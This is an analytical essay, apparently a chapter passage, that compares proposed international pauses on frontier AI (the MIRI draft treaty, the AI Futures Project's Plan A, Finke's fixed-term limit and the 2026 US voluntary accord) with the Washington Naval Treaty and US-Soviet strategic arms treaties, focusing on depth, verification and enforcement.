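Governments have not negotiated a pause, so the best guide to what one would require is researchers' drafts. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles, most with a commentary. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. Nobody can say how much more progress would produce such a system, so the draft restricts the steps towards it.

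### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The central limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site beforehand. A French laboratory would therefore need consent from the United States and China to train a medium-sized model. Smaller runs would need no approval. For models that already exist, the draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are free to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

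The second limit is on chips. The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run on a cluster of the permitted size would be very slow. Owners of larger clusters could keep running existing models, provided inspectors could verify that they weren't training new ones.

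Compute limits alone would not hold back AI capabilities for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began. So the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that is banned outright. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

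An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds, and either council member could veto those changes.

### Breach and withdrawal

A party that suspected another of a breach would first ask for an explanation. The other party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. At the extreme, Protective Actions include sabotage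 by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres.

The first steps fit the management approach that Chayes and Chayes favour, and the last ones fit the enforcement that Downs favours. But the council acts only by consensus. Read literally, the MIRI draft would let the United States or China, the two states whose compliance matters most, block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The old GATT's dispute procedure had the same weakness.

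To make up for this, the draft lets each party act alone. If a party had credible evidence that anyone, member or not, was working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits, it could take Protective Actions without waiting for the council. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and diplomacy first. The other parties would promise in advance not to treat such an action as a provocation and not to retaliate. The council would review each action, again by consensus. Between Washington and Beijing, then, enforcement would depend on what each could detect and threaten. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness. But it's hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after an air strike on its data centres.

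The agreement would have no end date. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording familiar from arms control treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues say that these exit terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find, and acknowledge that the terms would be hard to apply. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to spend its notice year dismantling its data centres. The clause might still be useful as a warning, because a state that refused to dismantle them before leaving would show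 the others what it intended. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

### How deep the draft is

A freeze at today's level of capability would look deep only compared with the trend, but the MIRI draft would be deep even compared with the situation at signing, because it limits new models to less compute than developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about three times the permitted compute. According to MIRI, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The agreement would limit new models to less than a tenth of the compute used for any of these.

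The contrast is even starker in money. Half a million dollars' worth of chips could complete the largest run that the draft permits in about two years. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reports that OpenAI's chief executive projects that future frontier models could need $100 billion in capital per training run. It also puts Chinese AI investment at $98 billion for 2025, up 48 per cent in a year. In *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Fortune (October 2026) gives the capital spending that the largest American companies plan for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together these come to as much as $740 billion.

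A pause would not waste all of this money. Some of it goes on things other than AI, and companies could keep selling access to the models they already have. But investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how much the data centres would be worth if those models were never built. Political resistance would probably depend more on what companies hoped to earn than on what they had already spent.

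The burden would fall unevenly on governments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. A state that is behind gives up less by stopping, and China might well prefer an enforced tie to losing. But Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes, and the MIRI draft would require such access for any run above 10²² FLOP. The main burden on the United States would therefore be the loss of its advantage, while China would mainly have to let foreigners look inside its laboratories, which American companies would dislike too.

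A pause would also become deeper over time. In the tariff model, a 5 per cent cut is as hard to keep in the tenth year as in the first, but a fixed limit on training holds parties further and further below what they could have built. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. If deeper treaties need larger penalties, a penalty that was large enough at signing could later become too small, even if no government had changed its mind about the risks.

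### The case for paying the price

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks besides the lost lead: forgone benefits from better AI, losses to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some danger that governments would abuse the new powers. They argue that the alternative is worse. They say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and societies take strict precautions against risks, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

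These figures are opinions, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. But the argument would still have force if the true risk were 1 per cent. A stronger objection is that a halt might not remove the risk, for instance if a secret project carried on while everyone else stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could fail in this way, and that world leaders may then have to weigh the risk of that project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

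States' compliance would depend more on whether their governments believe in the danger than on how large it is. Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat "illusory", which would make a pause close to a coordination game. But they also want military action available as a last resort against governments that "wrongly perceive" superintelligence as beneficial, so they have designed the agreement for a mixed-motive game as well.

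In mid-2025, they acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. The conference version, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), published in July 2026, repeats that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI replies that political will for many policies is absent until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could create it. Some public pressure already exists. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll in September in which 55 per cent of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good.

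Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wanted to, and that the rivalry makes enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". It expects any durable system of governance to follow a crisis that makes doing nothing clearly worse than cooperating.

MIRI and Chatham House agree more than their tone suggests, because both think something may have to frighten governments before they agree to a pause. If two rivals signed only after a shock had changed their beliefs, the treaty would screen states in von Stein's sense: its first members would be governments that already wanted to stop. They would probably comply at first with little pressure. Compliance would be harder to sustain years later, once the fear had faded and new leaders had taken office.

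MIRI suggests that governments work up to the full draft in stages. The two powers would start with a joint declaration and limited information sharing, then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. European states built up their limits on air pollution in a similar way. But good compliance in the early stages would be weak evidence that states would comply with the last stage, which is much deeper.

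### A later pause: Plan A

Other designs would require less, or require it at a different time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, announced in *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

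The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing but speaks for himself, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. New training runs stop temporarily at the start, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which takes until about 2040 in the scenario.

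Plan A requires much less economic sacrifice than the MIRI draft. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander expects the economy to grow by more than 100 per cent a year in the 2030s, before superintelligence exists. Plan A requires about as much openness as the MIRI draft, since each country would have to let the other see what nearly all of its AI chips were doing.

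But Plan A's hardest demand comes last. When the long pause begins, both countries would have far more chips than today and machines as able as the best human researchers. The next step would be superintelligence, and an agreement would be the main thing stopping them from taking it. Each would probably be more tempted to break out than it is now, and the other might have less time to respond. In the plan's favour, the parties would by then have years of practice at inspecting each other, and the group calculates that a state working with its hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI prefers to stop earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that once dangerous systems exist, inspectors have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is more invasive.

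Plan A doesn't recommend a much longer halt, on the grounds that one would be unlikely to last. Alexander points out that nuclear arms agreements have lapsed after a few decades or sooner, that hidden projects make progress every year, and that better algorithms will eventually let small laboratories do what now takes a huge data centre. Plan S, from the same group, is a longer halt, and one of the group's members wrote under the announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". Another commenter objected that Plan A doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas, so someone may find a method so efficient that controls on chips no longer matter. The MIRI draft bans the publication of such work for that reason, which restricts speech as well as industry.

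### A fixed term with an exit

Finke addresses how a pause should end, which MIRI mostly leaves to later negotiation. None of the eight earlier agreements surveyed in the paper lists criteria for deciding that its purpose is fulfilled and it can lapse. They mostly set out how a state may leave before then.

Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute. At the start, the parties would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption, and AI that escapes human control. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, a third of the notice the MIRI draft requires.

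The notice period is short because Finke worries about states that don't sign. Finke supposes that China and the members of NATO sign but some other state with fewer resources does not. If that state obtained enough chips to catch up, it might finish a large data centre quickly, since the fastest so far took around four months. The signatories would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no such state.

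A government might find this much easier to sign than an open-ended halt. But Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's chips and face only minor material penalties, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. On the enforcement account, reputational damage is a weak penalty for a deep treaty. The pause may be most likely to fail without a breach, since a government that wanted to resume could give notice, or refuse to agree to any conditions and wait. Every party might comply until the pause collapsed, so a good compliance record would not mean that the treaty had been effective.

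### What governments and companies have agreed so far

None of these designs resembles anything in force in December 2026. In the United States, the nearest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and Congress has not passed. Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. An international pause would need domestic laws like this because companies do most of the development. An American ban alone would bind only one country, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

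Existing commitments are far less demanding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also includes oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

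The accord now has deadlines. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. These terms do not require any company to delay or cancel a model.

Outsiders may also struggle to judge compliance with voluntary arrangements of this kind. A 2 June executive order led to a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

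International commitments are weaker still. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, a text from 2 September reproduced by the G20 Research Group (2026), opens with the promise of AI for productivity and growth. In November, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). After an earlier summit, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). These steps look a little like the beginning of MIRI's staged path, although neither government has said that they lead to a pause.

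If all six companies met their deadlines and kept every promise in the accord, Downs and colleagues would regard this as success at an easy task. Hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little compared with stopping a training run, so full compliance would be almost no evidence of how the same companies, or their governments, would behave under a pause. Chayes and Chayes would probably see more value in it, because auditors would gain experience, officials would learn what to ask for, and the parties could tighten the terms later.

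Both schools could be right, because the enforcement school's point is about evidence and the managerial school's is about preparation. An agreement to stop training frontier models would need people who know how to inspect a frontier laboratory, and the accord might help prepare them. Neither school could infer anything from perfect compliance with the joint guardrails, because there is no published rule yet that either government could break.

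## The Washington Naval Treaty: a deep agreement with weak checks

Unlike the guardrails discussed in Shenzhen, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had precise rules, and its parties had strong reasons to break them. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), then the main measure of naval power. The treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties. Downs and colleagues use it as a leading example of deliberate cheating, and report that scholars regard it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

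### What the treaty required

The treaty's full text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States. Its central provision capped each party's total tonnage.

| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US capital ship tonnage | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
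| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed to a ten-year building holiday from November 1921, during which they would start no capital ships, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two, for instance, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a party could build.

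The United States, Britain and Japan also had to get rid of their surplus capital ships, including unfinished ones. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition and other equipment, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

The same three powers also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Japanese had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of either rival's strength to win in the Western Pacific, and they accepted the lower ratio the Americans proposed in exchange for this ban. A larger American fleet would be less of a threat without a strong base nearby.

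The treaty had very few provisions for checking compliance. A party replacing a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others the new ship's start and completion dates, tonnage and main dimensions. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found no sign that the negotiators had considered a control agency. Navies apparently planned to rely on their attachés at embassies abroad and on other intelligence.

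### How deep it was

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994) describes the building race that the treaty interrupted. The United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, Britain had four very large ships under way, and Japan had just launched the *Mutsu*, the largest battleship in the world. The treaty let the United States complete two battleships and convert two other hulls into aircraft carriers, but required it to scrap the rest of its unfinished capital ships. The treaty was therefore deep even compared with the situation at signing, which a freeze on AI at today's level would not be.

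The treaty would have been deeper still if the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had got everything he asked for. He first proposed that each of the three main powers keep only one battleship of the newest generation. The Japanese objected that the *Mutsu* was already in service and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for her. In the final text, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States got two extra battleships, and Britain got the right to build two.

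Some of the scrapped ships might never have gone to sea even without the treaty. Burns and Urquidi think Japan lacked the resources for a long arms race, and Britain would have had to make large sacrifices so soon after a ruinous war. Americans of almost every political persuasion considered the spending a waste. The treaty was therefore probably less deep than the list of scrapped ships suggests.

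The treaty also constrained some parties more than others. The American fleet later stayed below its treaty limits, so some of those limits were not holding it back. But the United States could afford far more ships than Japan if it chose to build them. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that by accepting limits on its own fleet, Japan could get the Americans to reduce theirs.

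### Ambiguity and deliberate cheating

Downs and colleagues draw on two histories for their account of the violations: Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) and Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994). Their examples involve the United States, Japan and Italy.

The American case concerns the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the navy built on the hulls of unfinished battle cruisers. The treaty allowed each party two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but these were closer to 36,000, about 9 per cent over. The US Navy justified the excess with a clause that let parties add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. The justification is weak because the clause deals with the reconstruction of "retained" ships and the equipment of "existing tonnage", which does not seem to include a new carrier made from an unfinished hull. Still, the Americans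 could cite a treaty clause in their defence, and Chayes and Chayes would expect consultation to settle this kind of dispute.

The cruisers are harder to excuse. Japan's *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. For a ship declared at the 10,000-ton limit, that would allow about 2,000 extra tons of armour, engines or guns. The treaty defined tonnage as the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water, so the parties could hardly claim to have misunderstood it. A shipyard might miscalculate by a few per cent, but 20 per cent looks deliberate. Kaufman writes that the Japanese broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely".

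The largest excess that Downs and colleagues report is for the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. But Japan laid her down in November 1937, almost a year after the Washington treaty had expired, and no longer faced any limit on battleships. Japan deceived its rivals but did not violate the treaty, so Downs and colleagues should not have listed *Yamato* among the treaty's compliance problems. The next largest excess they report is 20 per cent, on cruisers.

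The dispute over Japan's Pacific mandates is less clear. These were former German islands that Japan governed on behalf of the League of Nations, and in the late 1920s and 1930s American officers suspected that Japan was secretly fortifying them. Downs and colleagues treat this as a breach, though they accept that the treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. The treaty's ban may not even have applied, because its list of Japanese islands leaves out the mandates, although the League's own terms did forbid Japan to fortify them. According to Burns and Urquidi, Japanese records did not support the suspicions.

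Japan had allowed no naval observers and only a few civilians to tour the islands, so the United States had no good way to check whether it was complying. American officers scorned inspection at first but gradually came to want it. By then, suspicion about the islands had helped persuade them that Japan would probably not honour any treaty. If Burns and Urquidi are right about the records, Japan was distrusted for a breach it had not committed, and an inspection might have prevented that.

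Burns and Urquidi go further and conclude that the parties appear to have honoured all the naval treaties, which is too generous given the cruisers. They note that the attachés rarely complained of lacking information, but Kaufman argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and attachés who missed a violation would not have known to complain. An attaché could count the ships in a harbour and estimate their length, but he couldn't weigh them. This probably explains why the known breaches concern the size and guns of individual ships and not the number of ships. The parties did keep the most important rule, since neither the United States nor Japan started a new battleship until the treaty had expired.

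The same study compares the naval treaties with other agreements made between the wars and finds no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. The Treaty of Versailles gave Allied commissions broad powers to inspect German disarmament, and Germany violated it far more often than the naval powers violated theirs. Burns and Urquidi think compliance depended on whether states had negotiated a treaty or had it forced on them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that inspection is useless. The victors insisted on inspecting Germany partly because they expected it to cheat, and inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

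### Why suspected breaches drew little response

Kaufman found that even when American officials knew about or suspected Japanese violations, domestic politics got in the way of an effective response. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had made the general point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), arguing that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the subject in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?".

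Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. A restorative response puts the injured state back where it would have been without the treaty. This is a poor deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response goes further, but the injured state must then be ready to spend more on arms and risk a new arms race. Iklé expected little help from world opinion, because its memory is short. He also thought an injured state might keep quiet to protect other policies it cared about more.

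Iklé was writing almost entirely about a ban on nuclear tests, but his question fits the naval treaty well. Until 1930 the parties could build as many cruisers as they liked, so the United States could lawfully have built more of its own to offset a few overweight Japanese ones. But it wasn't building even what the treaty allowed, and the public supported naval reduction so strongly that rearmament was politically difficult, so a threat to outbuild Japan would not have been very believable.

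The punitive option was to abandon the treaty, which would have freed Japan to build battleships. That would not have been worth it over a few thousand tons of cruiser. Any formal complaint would also have invited questions about the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

American tolerance therefore looks fairly sensible, and it resembles the later American patience with marginal Soviet breaches that Chayes and Chayes describe. The enforcement school can reasonably reply that Japan learned it could violate the treaty with little consequence. No party secretly built an extra battleship, so nobody knows whether a more serious breach would have drawn a stronger response.

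### How the system ended

For several years the parties deepened the agreement. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the holiday on building capital ships through 1936. It also set limits on types of warship whose numbers the Washington treaty had not restricted. According to Burns and Urquidi, the limits now covered more than 70 per cent of British, American and Japanese warships. The parties added no new inspectors or penalties, which counts against the view that treaties need stronger enforcement as they deepen, although the deeper version lasted only six years.

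Japan's leaders increasingly wanted an empire in Asia and believed naval limits would get in the way, and Burns and Urquidi think they were probably right. The Japanese public had come to see the tonnage ratio as a way for the Americans and British to assert their superiority. American officers had grown attached to the ratio and would not seriously explore alternatives.

Any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, though the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, about two years before that date. At a second conference in London, Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain before it would discuss anything else. They refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, no one seemed terribly troubled. American and British leaders were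 convinced they could win any arms race with Japan, and the Washington Post found "no cause for excitement". Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not national totals, and Britain withdrew from it when war came in 1939.

The treaty system ended when Japan lawfully withdrew. Cheating had weakened trust, but Japan left because it no longer wanted the bargain, and perfect verification would not have kept it in. A threat might have kept it in. Burns and Urquidi believe that with a more flexible public, the Roosevelt administration could have threatened to resume the naval race if Japan persisted. Downs's argument about penalties applies here too, although the penalty would have been for leaving the treaty rather than breaking it.

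### What about fourteen years of restraint achieved

Goldstein and Maurer credit the conference with averting a race in "monster capital ships" between Britain, Japan and the United States. It saved the parties a great deal of money and eased tensions for about a decade. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, adds that the treaties had the unplanned benefit of letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, because they presented the change as equality.

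Hall also concludes that the system failed to stop naval rivalry, and that its collapse showed how vulnerable an arms treaty is when it leaves out some places and technologies. In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's point that the limits on big-gun ships stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. The treaty encouraged carrier building by letting a navy convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The parties complied with the limits on battleships while building up the weapons that later did much to replace them.

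Critics make the more serious charge that the treaty left the democracies unprepared for war. Goldstein and Maurer write that it kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. Burns and Urquidi instead blame the American failure to build ships, and argue that the gap might have been wider without limits on Japan. For the United States, Burns and Urquidi have the stronger case, because it didn't build all the tonnage it was allowed. The treaty may still be partly at fault if it made voters and legislators feel safe enough not to pay for ships.

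The other parties had time to react when Japan left the treaty. The *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. Few treaties could give their parties longer to respond, yet the United States was still militarily inferior in the Far East in 1941.

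## Strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of major agreements limiting their strategic nuclear weapons, which have the range to reach the other's homeland. None of the agreements set a penalty for breach. Most rivals never reach such agreements, but these two governments could do so without trusting each other very much because, by the 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. In the 1930s, by contrast, a naval attaché could not weigh a Japanese cruiser.

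### How much each treaty required

| Treaty | Signed | Main requirement | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Five-year term ran out in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | No nationwide defence against missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Fewer launchers and bombers | United States never ratified it |
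| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | About 30% fewer delivery vehicles and 40% fewer warheads | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Further cuts, and no land-based missiles with multiple warheads | Never took effect |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Further cuts in strategic forces | New START replaced it in 2011 |
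| New START | 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed delivery vehicles | Expired in February 2026 |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in strategic forces, so neither side had to give up a large lead.

The early treaties required very little. As Downs and colleagues describe it, SALT I froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing numbers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both countries could add missiles on submarines and improve existing ones, for instance by fitting several warheads to each. SALT II required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads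 grow by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers, each side's total stock of weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what both sides already planned to build.

The depth of the ABM Treaty is harder to judge because it changed. In 1972 neither side had the technology for an effective nationwide defence, so forgoing one was probably a modest sacrifice. The sacrifice was larger by the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted defences in space. A fixed limit on frontier AI would also become deeper over time.

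The later treaties appear to have made much deeper cuts. The INF Treaty abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I made the cuts shown in the table. The actual cut in warheads under START I is uncertain because its counting rules credited some bombers with fewer weapons than they could carry.

### Did the treaties cause the later cuts?

Downs and colleagues accept that the cuts were significant compared with both the situation at signing and the earlier trend, but both baselines came from the Soviet Union, which soon ceased to exist. They point out that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. On this view, a poorer and less hostile Russia might have retired many of its missiles without a treaty.

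Supporters of arms control give the treaties more credit. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) says the two countries dramatically reduced their stockpiles "thanks to" their bilateral agreements. The reductions coincided with the agreements but also with the end of the Cold War, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

The evidence is better for the INF Treaty. The two leaders signed it four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and the Soviet General Staff was deeply unhappy with it. Moscow gave up missiles in Asia that had formed part of its defences against China and against American bases in Japan. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, quotes the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) as calling their loss "a major concession". Mikhail Gorbachev's new thinking made the treaty possible,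 but he also got American missiles removed in return. The INF Treaty was therefore probably deep when he signed it. START I is much harder to judge, because the Soviet Union lasted only five months after signing it.

By the time of New START, both arsenals were far smaller. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, estimates that without limits the two countries could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. This shows how large a buildup the treaty could have prevented, but not whether either government would have built up to that level. The treaty's depth depends on what they would have done without it.

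### Satellites, data and inspectors

The treaties of the 1970s relied on national technical means, the diplomatic term for the satellites, radars and listening posts a state uses to watch another from outside its territory. The parties agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. The SALT agreements limited launchers partly because satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine in port but can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

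The INF Treaty added on-site inspectors, who could watch the other side destroy its missiles and visit the bases where it had kept them. Under START I and New START, each side regularly declared how many weapons it had and where they were, and the other sent inspectors to a sample of the declared sites at short notice. A false declaration was risky because satellite images or an inspection might reveal it. Officials from both sides could also raise suspicions privately in standing commissions.

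If one party cheated, the other could respond without needing a treaty clause. Both countries took warheads off missiles but kept many in storage, and could put them back. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary of state, publicly mentioned this "non-deployed nuclear capacity" the day after New START ended. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides began reloading.

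Reloading is what Iklé called a restorative response, which only takes away the cheat's gain. It is a more believable threat than building new cruisers was under the naval treaties, because the warheads already exist. A cheat would also gain less, because a few hundred extra warheads would not let either country destroy the other's whole arsenal and escape retaliation. A comparable threat under a pause would be to restart training quickly, but it would deter a breakout only if the other parties could catch up in time.

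### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side large radars to warn of a missile attack, but only on the edge of its territory and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors, which the treaty strictly limited, against incoming warheads. Krepon explains that the rule on location was meant to spare each side from having to assume the worst about the other's plans.

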